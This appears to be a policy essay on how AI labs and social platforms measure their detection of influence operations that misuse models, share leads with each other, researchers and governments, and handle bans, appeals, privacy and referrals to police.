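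A lab could estimate, rather than guess, how much its models help people produce material for influence operations by giving volunteers a harmless version of the task, such as creating a set of consistent personas for a fictional town. It would randomly assign volunteers to use its best model, an open-weight model or no AI. Independent judges who did not know what each volunteer had used could then rate the results. This would not measure persuasion in the real world. The lab should repeat the test with each major model release, because both its own models and the alternatives keep improving.

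### Measures a lab could publish

Nobody can measure the harm that enforcement prevents with much confidence. A lab can measure how well its own detection and enforcement perform, and five figures would be far more informative than the number of networks it has removed:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Median number of days from an operation's first use of the model to the first internal alert | Leaves out operations that nobody has found |
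| Share found by outsiders | Operations that came from outside tips, divided by all operations | Falls if outsiders stop looking |
| Return rate | Banned operations that the lab catches again within six months, divided by all banned operations | Misses operators who return unnoticed or go elsewhere |
| Error rate | Mistaken bans in a random sample, divided by the size of the sample | Depends on who reviews the sample |
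| Recall on planted accounts | Simulated operations that the lab finds, divided by all those that testers ran | Real operators may be harder to catch |

The lab should also publish its slowest detection times, because a median can hide an operation that ran for a year. It should record the date of the ban separately, so that two weeks spent deliberately watching an operator don't count as slow detection, and two weeks spent ignoring an alert still show up as a delay.

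Two of the nine influence operation investigations in Anthropic's September 2026 report (22%) began with outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. The share may be different among the cases Anthropic left out. A high share is also ambiguous, because it might reflect weak detection or unusually good relations with researchers. Labs should therefore also track operations that outsiders discover independently and report how many they already knew about. If outsiders found 20 and the lab already knew about 12, its recall for that kind of operation would be about 60%.

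A return rate should count operations instead of accounts, since the Bangladeshi operator alone used 29 accounts. It also needs careful interpretation, because a lab can count only the returns it detects. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a probable Russian operation had come back after an earlier ban, so the ban had not stopped the operators, but OpenAI could still recognize them. If a lab detects no returns, it may have deterred every banned operator, but more likely it has failed to recognize those that came back.

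Meta has set a useful precedent by publishing error rates. It reported that its enforcement precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These averages cover all kinds of content and may not apply to influence operations, but they are much more informative than Meta's earlier figure. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. A platform can achieve that just by taking fewer actions. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 250 removals with 25 mistakes, it has cut mistakes by 75%, but its precision is still 90%. Social Media Today noted in 2025 that Meta was taking less action in several areas.

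To estimate how often they ban accounts by mistake, labs should have reviewers who did not work on the original investigation examine a random sample of bans, without knowing what the investigators concluded. Counting successful appeals alone would miss many mistakes, because many people who wrongly lose an account will just open another or switch to a competitor.

Recall on planted accounts is the only one of these measures for which the lab knows the true number of accounts to find. An outside team would run simulated influence operations on the lab's service without telling the lab's investigators. Some should copy known operations, and others should use methods the lab has not reported. The team should include single-account operations, which are the hardest to detect with methods that compare accounts. It should not publish any of the propaganda, so the test would measure only how well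 the lab detects misuse from activity on its own service, not whether investigators could match the text to posts on X.

The results would be rough at first. If the team ran 20 operations and the lab found 12, the lab's estimated recall would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Repeating the test every six months would narrow the interval and show whether detection was improving. The lab should not learn the team's plans in advance, or it could prepare for the test instead of for real operators.

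A lab should publish recall and the error rate together, because either figure could look excellent by itself. The lab could make almost no mistakes by banning only the most blatant operators, or catch nearly every operator by banning anyone who asks for a batch of political posts.

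## Sharing leads among companies, researchers and governments

A company that finds one part of an influence operation often needs someone else's lead to find the rest. François and douek recount that Facebook's 2017 list of roughly 450 suspected Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts gave Twitter only 22 matches, but that Twitter then found another 179 accounts by searching for those connected to the 22.

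Finding material that matches a shared lead does not always identify the accounts behind an operation. In October 2017, Pinterest found material from the IRA's campaign, but the agency did not appear to have posted it there itself. Ordinary users had copied it from Facebook and other sites, so banning everyone who posted it would mostly have punished people the IRA had fooled. Similarly, in October 2019, after other platforms had reported low-quality propaganda about Hong Kong, Reddit found such material in two of its forums but no sign of widespread coordination. One-sided posts do not break Reddit's rules.

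### What companies pass on

A lead can be anything from a single domain to a finished report:

| Form | Example | How the recipient can use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A domain, an internet address or an ad image | Search its own records for the same trace | Innocent people may share the trace |
| Account list | Facebook's 450 accounts | Look for the same people on its own service | The sender's mistakes spread |
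| Method | An unusual chain of redirects, or a fixed format for prompts | Build a detector for that behavior | Operators change the method if they learn of it |
| Finished report | OpenAI's reports on named operations | Start an investigation or compare attributions | It may arrive months after the operation began |

Companies' most developed channels for sharing leads are for fraud. Meta exchanges information with more than 95 partners through its Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE), partly via the Global Signal Exchange, which also includes governments. In one case, a partner's list of ad accounts led Meta to more than 10,000 accounts and other assets that targeted older Americans with ads about government benefits. Meta removed them, blocked the scammers' domains and shared those domains with its partners.

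For influence operations, Meta relies more on private contacts between investigators and on a public repository of indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. In March 2026 Meta said it aims to report comprehensively on the influence networks it removes and to share supporting indicators, whereas in December 2025 it had said it would cover only notable cases.

Meta's indicators help some recipients more than others. In a May 2025 report on a Romanian network, Meta named six X accounts, two YouTube channels and five TikTok accounts, so those platforms could look into them at once. For its own services, Meta gave only totals, such as 658 Facebook accounts. An AI lab that wanted to know whether its model had written those accounts' posts would have to ask Meta for the names.

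The same report warns against tying an account to an operation solely because it shared the operation's links, and Pinterest's experience shows why.

### From Google to an older Iranian operation

In early 2025 Google's threat intelligence analysts told Meta about part of an Iranian network aimed at Azeri speakers in Azerbaijan and Turkey. Many of its fake accounts posed as female journalists or pro-Palestinian activists. Meta removed 17 Facebook accounts, 22 Pages and 21 Instagram accounts. It also found links to STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that Microsoft and OpenAI had reported in August 2024.

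Microsoft described STORM-2035 as a group of websites posing as American news outlets, some for liberal readers and some for conservative ones. A week later, OpenAI said Microsoft's report had helped it find ChatGPT accounts writing articles and social media posts for the operation. Meta could see another part of the operation, the fake accounts of the Azeri network, which were aimed at a different region. If the companies had not shared leads, that network might have looked like a separate and much smaller problem.

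The published evidence for the connection is thin, however. Meta does not say what the links were, so readers cannot tell whether one team ran both operations or two teams used the same contractor. The 2024 reports had been public for months, but Meta says its investigation into the Azeri network began with a private lead from Google. Publishing a report does not ensure that the right investigator will connect it to activity on another service.

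### The US bodies that passed on leads

The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017, could tell platforms about people they would have struggled to identify alone. In September 2020, for example, an FBI tip led Facebook to 13 accounts and two Pages connected to Peace Data, a fake left-wing news site run by people linked to the IRA. Peace Data had hired real freelance journalists who did not know who was behind it, so their articles would have given an investigator little reason for suspicion.

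Universities and research groups also passed on leads. In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track false claims about voting. Most of these claims came from Americans, not foreign operations. According to the partnership's final report, platforms acted on about 35% of the links it sent them, mostly by adding labels, and removed 13% of all the links. They took no action on nearly two thirds, so it is hard to argue that they simply obeyed the researchers.

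Most of these bodies have since closed or given up this work:

| Body | Its role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election Integrity Partnership | Tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and 2022 | Did not return for the 2024 election |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Analyzed networks that platforms had removed | Alex Stamos, its founding director, left that post in November 2023; Platformer reported in June 2024 that Stanford was winding it down, though the university denied it was closing |
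| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Exposed foreign propaganda abroad | Closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew it; the department closed a successor office in April 2025 |
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Gave platforms tips about foreign operations | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election disinformation staff at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Forwarded election officials' reports of false posts to platforms in 2020 | The agency put them on leave in February 2025 |

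### Murthy v. Missouri

The closures followed a long dispute over whether officials had used these channels to censor Americans. Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government in May 2022, and five social media users joined them. They argued that the White House, the FBI, CISA and health agencies had pressured platforms to remove lawful posts, especially about COVID-19 and elections.

On July 4, 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana ordered many officials to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. He also barred them from working with the Stanford researchers for that purpose, a restriction that an appeals court soon lifted. The Supreme Court suspended the rest of the order that October. In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek such an order. They had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies,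 was likely to harm them in the future. The majority therefore did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms or only tried to persuade them. The three dissenters thought the White House had probably used coercion.

The plaintiffs' underlying concern is serious. A government whose agency sends a tip can also investigate, regulate or sue the company, so the company may take a request as an order even if nobody threatens it. If the company removes a post, the user may never learn that an official was involved. François and douek point out that these tips do not appear in platforms' reports on government takedown requests, which typically count only formal legal orders.

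A government warning can also do damage when officials put no pressure on the company. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned Facebook about a possible Russian operation involving Joe Biden's family and the Ukrainian company Burisma. When the New York Post published a story about a laptop belonging to Biden's son, Facebook temporarily showed it to fewer people while waiting for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in an August 2024 letter to Congress that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. In the Peace Data case, the FBI had pointed to a particular operation that Facebook could check against its own records, whereas the warning about the Biden family described a subject that real journalists might also write about.

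The case for keeping the channels is that governments know things companies cannot. A platform representative told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by myparliament.ca, that enforcement had pushed operations toward methods like those of Cold War espionage, which governments were often best placed to see. The representative cited the 2024 US indictment concerning Tenet Media, an American company that prosecutors said had received nearly $10 million from employees of the Russian broadcaster RT. The crucial evidence in that case was financial. Tenet's commentators were real people posting under their own names, so a search for fake accounts would not have found them.

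The litigation also interrupted warnings that the judge had allowed. His order expressly permitted officials to tell companies about foreign attempts to influence elections, but that November Meta said officials had stopped doing so in July. Agencies may have found it safer to say nothing than to decide which conversations were legal. Some contact resumed in 2024.

Closing the channels removed a source of both political pressure and evidence, and nobody can count the tips that officials would have sent. A narrower rule could have kept much of the benefit by letting officials give companies domains, accounts and payment records connected to foreign operators, while barring them from asking companies to remove particular opinions. The US government still works this way on fraud. In May 2026, fifteen months after the attorney general disbanded the task force, the FBI helped Meta run a joint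 action against scam centers.

### When the source has its own operation

A government may also want a company to remove a rival's accounts but leave its own alone. In December 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed two Russian networks, along with one that people associated with the French military had used to target audiences in Mali and the Central African Republic. Politico then revealed that the French government had emailed Facebook evidence of Russian disinformation in Africa while the French network was active.

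The French evidence may still have been accurate. An interested party can have better information than anyone else because it watches its rival closely. But it may report only its rival's activity, so a company that investigates only the tips it receives will end up enforcing the informant's priorities. In this case Facebook also found and named the French network, as a rule based on behavior should lead it to do.

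François and douek warn that governments could use vague policies and informal relationships with platforms for their own ends. Companies could make this easier to detect by publishing how many leads they received from each government and how many they acted on. A platform that received 90 leads from France about Russia and none about France would know to look for French operations itself.

### The "content cartel" objection

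Cooperation among companies raises similar concerns even when no government is involved. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) describes these cartels as arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or people without adequate oversight. A user can at least go elsewhere if one company makes a bad decision, but has nowhere to go if all the companies make it together, and may not know whom to blame.

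Douek traces how such arrangements spread. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image of child sexual abuse into a digital fingerprint so that other services can block copies. Few people objected, because the material is illegal and fairly easy to define. Companies later built a similar database for terrorist material, whose definition is much more contested, and began to coordinate against influence operations. In September 2019 US law enforcement agencies met Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter to discuss the coming election, but few details emerged.

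Even the child abuse databases have contained a serious error. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization, wrongly added the cover of a Scorpions album to its list. Internet providers that used the list blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in the United Kingdom could no longer edit any page on Wikipedia.

Douek accepts that operations spread across many services and that competition between platforms cannot solve the problem, so she does not conclude that companies should work alone. She calls for independent oversight and cites a Stanford proposal for a coordinating body with legal protection from antitrust claims.

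Her objection applies most strongly when a recipient acts automatically. The British providers blocked whatever was on the list, whereas Reddit investigated and decided that the posts it found were genuine. AI labs so far seem to act more like Reddit. When OpenAI warned Anthropic about the user in the Kenyan case, Anthropic investigated that user's activity on Claude. A shared list of banned customers would be much more dangerous, because someone wrongly banned by one lab could lose access to all the leading models for work or study. Outsiders would also find that mistake harder to notice than a missing Wikipedia page.

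### What AI labs exchange

Labs and platforms exchange leads. OpenAI told Meta about the Russian operation behind the fake International Burke Institute, and Meta found 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Meta could see things that OpenAI could not, including about $6,400 in ad spending and Instagram videos of invented analysts talking to the camera. It also found that the operators had placed papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic sites. The Pages had only about 200 followers, so the main benefit was a fuller account of how the operation worked.

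Meta says its own investigation found links to people in Russia, but it does not explain how it found them. The finding would strengthen OpenAI's attribution considerably if the links came from devices or payments, but hardly at all if Meta relied on what OpenAI told it.

Outside researchers can supply knowledge of the people and organizations behind an operation that neither AI providers nor social platforms have. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a case it calls GTG-04001. The user was a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced material for a local radio station that the Wagner Group had founded. The researchers knew the people and the station, while Anthropic could see the user's office work, which included employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president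 and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to fire, and kept records on opposition politicians.

Anthropic says reporting by researchers at All Eyes on Wagner helped start its review and independently confirmed the identities of those involved. But if the group's tip named a person, the same report cannot also confirm that Anthropic identified the right one. Anthropic would need separate evidence, such as documents or account details from Claude. It says its own investigation did connect the user to Politology, the Wagner influence branch now thought to be under Russian foreign intelligence.

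Anthropic also gives indicators to other companies and researchers, and publishes some of these indicators. For example, it published an identifier shared by the 70 fake local news sites, which a platform or researcher could use to find sites that Anthropic missed.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

AI labs already have a formal agreement to share information, but it was not designed for influence operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the agreement, which the nonprofit's six members signed in March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories:

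| Category | Examples | Relevance to influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks and poisoned training data | Covers a trick for getting around refusals, but not the propaganda campaign that used it |
| Threats | People trying to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them | Might cover some operators, depending on how members read "unauthorized" |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by models | None of the examples involves political deception |

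The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* adds that the agreement concerns risks "unique to frontier AI". A propagandist who uses an ordinary account to ask for 50 comments is not attacking the model and does not need an unusually capable one. The Iranian users who evaded Anthropic's regional block might count as having gained unauthorized access, but including them on that basis would make an operator's location more important than the deception.

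The published terms do not mention customers' account records, but they allow members to share information about "threat actors" and "cyber-threat indicators", which could include some account details in a hacking case. Recipients may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving detection. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members had shared jailbreak collections, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, and the Forum planned to test sharing with companies outside its membership.

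Members have used the Forum to protect their own products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using it to detect competitors who train models on the answers of the companies' own models, a practice called adversarial distillation. Later that month the White House promised to promote wider sharing of information about such copying, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Large-scale copying probably leaves some of the same traces as mass-produced propaganda, such as many accounts sending similar automated requests. If labs can share those traces to protect their investments, they could also find a way to share evidence about influence operations.

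The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not. Few influence operations would seem serious enough for such an alert, since most reach almost nobody. The Forum distinguishes between reporting an incident after it has crossed a defined threshold and sharing early signs before anyone knows how serious they are. Labs and platforms mainly need to share early signs.

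### Acting at the same time

Companies usually act on a lead one after another, which gives operators time to adapt. The joint action against scam centers in May 2026 tried a different approach. The US Department of Justice, the Royal Thai Police, Meta and other companies planned their measures together, and each acted against a different part of the scammers' business:

| Participant | Action |
|---|---|
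| Meta | Removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups |
| Microsoft | Suspended about 20,000 accounts |
| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | Froze more than $3 million |
| SpaceX | Cut off thousands of Starlink satellite internet kits |
| Royal Thai Police | Arrested 63 people |

Suppose a scam center can replace any one of these services within a week. If the companies act a month apart, the center can replace the services one at a time, using its remaining accounts and money. If they act on the same day, it has to rebuild everything without those resources, and its operators can't use the first company's action as a warning to move their money.

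The results do not show how much the timing helped. Meta removed the 1.4 million assets before and during the operation, and would presumably have removed many of them anyway. The arrests are more impressive, because a company cannot arrest people. A fair test would compare how quickly similar centers recovered after joint actions with how quickly they recovered after separate ones.

Influence operations offer fewer opportunities for this kind of joint action. Acting together against the 70 fake news sites would have required Anthropic to ban the Claude account, X to suspend more than 300 accounts and a hosting company to take down the sites. The hosting company might reasonably refuse, because publishing slanted articles under invented names is often legal. There may also be no stolen money to freeze and nobody for the police to arrest. But a lab and a platform could still agree to ban the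 operators on the same date, so that operators banned from one service would not have time to protect their accounts on the other.

### What an exchange between labs and platforms would need

The Frontier Model Forum would be a practical place to start, because its members Google, Meta and Microsoft run platforms as well as AI models. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum director's testimony to Congress, argues that building on existing channels is faster than creating new ones. The members would have to widen their agreement to cover influence operations and bring in X, TikTok and Telegram, where many of these operations publish.

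Participants would need common names and formats. For example, Anthropic uses the name GTG-20006 for a hacking group that it considers consistent with the one others call Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft named one of the group's techniques CaptiveCrunch. Security companies are used to translating such names, but a small platform may not realize that two reports concern the same people. STIX, the format for threat data, can carry indicators, and a catalog called DISARM describes the methods of influence operations much as MITRE ATT&CK describes those of hackers. Each indicator should have a date, because an internet address that belonged to an operator in March may belong to someone else by June.

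#### Stopping errors from spreading

A recipient also needs to know where a claim came from. Suppose a lab is 60% sure that an account belongs to an operation, so the odds are 3 to 2. A platform runs its own test, which flags 80% of accounts that belong to operations and 10% of innocent ones. A positive result is eight times as likely for an operation's account as for an innocent one, so it raises the odds to 24 to 2, a probability of about 92%. A positive result from a second platform's equally good and independent test would raise the probability to 99%.

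If the platforms only repeat the lab's conclusion, it is still 60% likely to be right, but three companies now appear to agree. Anyone sharing a lead should therefore state who first made the claim and on what evidence, and anyone confirming it later should include only new evidence. If the original company corrects its claim, it can then tell everyone who relied on it. Shared tips also distort estimates of how many operations remain undetected, and recording the source would help with this.

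Recipients should tell the sender what they found, because otherwise a lab might keep sending bad leads for years. The reply could be short, saying only that the recipient confirmed the lead, found nothing, found the account but no violation, or thinks the lead was wrong. Over time, the replies would show the sender which kinds of indicators to trust. If recipients confirmed 90 of 100 domains but only 30 of 100 IP addresses, the sender could keep sharing domains and hold back addresses until it had other evidence.

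#### Privacy and legal protection

A lab can share most of what a platform needs without revealing anyone's conversations. The platform can search for a domain, a public account name or text that has already appeared online without knowing what else the user asked the model.

Email addresses and phone numbers are more sensitive. Companies sometimes replace them with hashes, strings of characters computed from the original, so that two companies can look for matches without exchanging readable lists. Hashing gives phone numbers little protection, because a modern graphics card can compute the hash of every possible ten-digit number in under a minute. Private set intersection is better because it lets two companies find the entries they have in common without revealing the others. They should use it only for accounts that at least one of them already has good reason to suspect.

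A platform might also ask a lab whether its model wrote a particular post. Answering could expose an anonymous dissident or whistleblower who used a chatbot to improve their writing. The lab should answer only if its own investigators have already linked the user to an operation, and otherwise give the same reply whether or not it has a match.

Companies also need to know what they can legally share. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and on whether information that companies voluntarily give the government could become public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some protection when they exchanged technical evidence of hacking, but its definitions fit malware much better than propaganda. Its original term ended in September 2025.

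Antitrust law is a reasonable concern because these companies compete. ProMarket has warned that a cyber defense alliance of AI companies could become a front for an illegal cartel. It recommends business review letters, which let companies ask the Justice Department about a proposed collaboration before they begin. An exchange would be easier to defend if members shared evidence but decided on bans independently. Members should not discuss prices, products or which customers to refuse, and an outside auditor should be able to check that they do not.

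Government leads should go into the same system, labeled with the name of the agency that sent them. Officials would supply facts that a company could test and would not recommend a penalty. The exchange could publish yearly totals for each government, including how many leads companies rejected. It might have to delay publishing details of ongoing investigations, but agencies have less reason to send leads they could not defend in public if they know those leads will eventually be counted.

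## Appeals, researcher access and legal duties

When companies share leads, an innocent person can lose several accounts because of one company's mistake. That person usually has to appeal to the same companies, because each one writes its own rules, investigates suspects and decides the penalty. Regulators, researchers and independent appeal bodies can check some of this work at social platforms, but much less of it at AI labs.

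### Real people in fake networks

When Facebook removed 32 suspicious Pages and accounts in July 2018, it also took down the event page for a genuine counterprotest against a white nationalist rally in Washington. A fake Page called "Resisters" had created the event page and recruited five legitimate Pages to co-host it. "Resisters" was linked to Russia by a known Internet Research Agency account that had been one of the Page's administrators for only seven minutes. More than 600 people had said they would attend the protest. In CBS News' *Protest organizers upset that Facebook disabled their event's page*, local activists said they had begun planning the protest before the event page existed and had supplied everything on it.

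Facebook contacted the people who ran the five Pages to explain what it had done. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the activists had no chance to show they were helping to run the event, or to dispute its creators' alleged Russian connections. One organizer, April Goggans, said they had spent 18 hours "having to prove we exist". Facebook could have removed "Resisters" and left the event to its real hosts, with a notice about who had created it.

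Meta moved closer to this approach in December 2025, when it revised its policy to help "uninvolved authentic communities" stay on its services even if an operation had targeted, managed or co-opted them. The change could protect a real group whose administrator turns out to be fake. But it also means more work for investigators, who have to separate the members from the operators, and an operation may keep some of its audience.

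AI labs have a similar problem with shared accounts. Suppose a marketing firm has 40 employees on one business plan and one of them is writing for a covert client. Banning the firm would also punish the other 39, who may know nothing about it. The lab could remove that employee's access and ask the firm for an explanation, unless the evidence suggests that the firm itself sells covert influence, as the French agency behind the 70 news sites did.

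### Independent review of bans

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently, but the Board did not decide a case about an account ban until 2026. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board upheld Meta's permanent ban of an Instagram user who had made severe threats against a journalist. It criticized the process in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, saying that delays had left the journalist at risk and deprived the user of opportunities to change his behavior. Meta had not made public the restrictions it places on Instagram accounts before disabling them.

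The Board also criticized the lack of human oversight, even when Meta disables longstanding accounts with many followers and their owners appeal, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. It wanted users to be able to explain themselves in writing, which would have helped the Washington organizers. But the Board made no formal recommendations and treated the decision as something of a test case, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

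The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a second case on December 2, about how little evidence can justify a ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account because its name included a racial slur and its profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. The account had no other content. Meta referred the case to the Board and acknowledged that it sometimes bans an account because of a single element of its profile.

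Political accounts need particular care because a successful appeal may come too late. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for wrongly removing an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterm elections, and for restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's president during that country's election. Meta blamed technical glitches for the "No Kings" removal, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The Board asked why the movement's accounts were not in cross-check, a program that requires human review before Meta takes serious action against certain accounts.

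Labs could use a similar list for newsrooms, election campaigns and human rights groups. Twitter's protection of covert US military accounts shows how a company can abuse such a list, so being on it should guarantee only a second review.

European users can also take some disputes to an outside body under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and just over half were within its scope, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reported that more than three quarters of the body's early decisions favored users.

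That does not mean platforms are wrong three times out of four. People with a strong case are more likely to complain, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many default decisions, in which the user wins because the platform never sent the disputed content. An outside body that reviewed AI labs' decisions would need to see private conversations, but users could give permission when filing an appeal.

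### What a lab's reversal rate can show

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the number of appeals and the number of bans it reverses. The table combines figures from Anthropic (2025) and later updates up to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026):

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
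| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about one ban in 270. Its error rate was probably higher, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and some valid appeals fail. If every reversal corrects a mistake, then

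wrongful bans = reversals / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic does not publish either share, and the answer depends heavily on both:

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 80% | 175,000 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 15% |

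All three rows are consistent with the published figures, although the last one may be too pessimistic.

The jump in reversals from 3.3% to 10.6% of appeals is also hard to interpret. Bans rose almost eightfold at the same time, and a rapid expansion of automated enforcement could have caught more innocent people. Reviewers may have become more lenient, or the mix of bans may have changed. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban, and a traveler may find that accusation easier to disprove than one of fraud.

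These figures are weak evidence about influence operations, which account for a tiny fraction of the 11.4 million bans. Anthropic could be wrong about every operation in its threat reports without noticeably changing the overall rate. To fix this, it would need to publish the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals for each type of violation.

Platforms' figures have similar problems. *DSA appeals*, an analysis of reports filed under the DSA, finds that companies fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome in late 2025. Many of those complaints probably concerned single posts, and companies define a complaint differently, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in one quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, and most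 of the items people posted were never candidates for removal. Meta's later precision figures, which divide mistakes by enforcement actions, are more useful.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI publishes separate EU data under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions over one piece of content, so the totals don't show how many people lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA.

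Labs should tell banned users which rule they broke and roughly when, and let them reply in writing to someone who did not make the original decision. They can do this without revealing which signal exposed an operation. Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of the Oversight Board, similarly argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that users need a way to object to harmful chatbot answers, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. They also point out that labs' rules are short. OpenAI's ran to just over 1,000 words, compared with about 80 pages for Meta's community standards. Short rules are easier to read, but a banned consultant can't tell from them where the lab draws the line between persuasion and deception.

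### Who reads flagged conversations

A lab can't investigate misuse without reading some private conversations, including innocent ones. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag activity and trained staff then examine it in context, including surrounding messages and patterns over time. The staff have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI does not say how many conversations its staff read or how many flags they dismiss, so outsiders can't tell how much privacy innocent users lose for each violation found.

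The risk to users also depends on how long the lab keeps their conversations. Under policies published in 2025, OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, while Anthropic could keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years. A court can override such a policy. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order lasted until September.

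Governments also ask for stored conversations. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the next six months, it received 146. These are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a dissident has far more to fear from such a request than most users do.

Some business customers have agreements under which the lab stores none of their text. These agreements protect confidential work, but they make a wrongful ban harder to correct, because a reviewer cannot check whether a classifier was right to flag a request unless the customer kept a copy. Labs could ask these customers to keep their own records for a limited period and provide them if they appeal. For ordinary accounts, a lab could keep the evidence behind a ban until the time for appeals has passed, and after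 that keep only a short summary with the technical traces it needs to recognize the operator again.

### When a lab tells the police

A shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 changed the debate over when labs should report users. Police alleged that 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Several employees had urged managers to alert them, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*.

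OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account, but human reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, which no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company discovered the suspect's second ChatGPT account only after police had named her. The ban therefore had not alerted anyone who could intervene or reliably kept her off the service.

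British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*; Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has yet tested the claims or applied such a duty to an AI company. If the plaintiffs win, labs will have a strong reason to report anyone whose conversation might later look like a warning.

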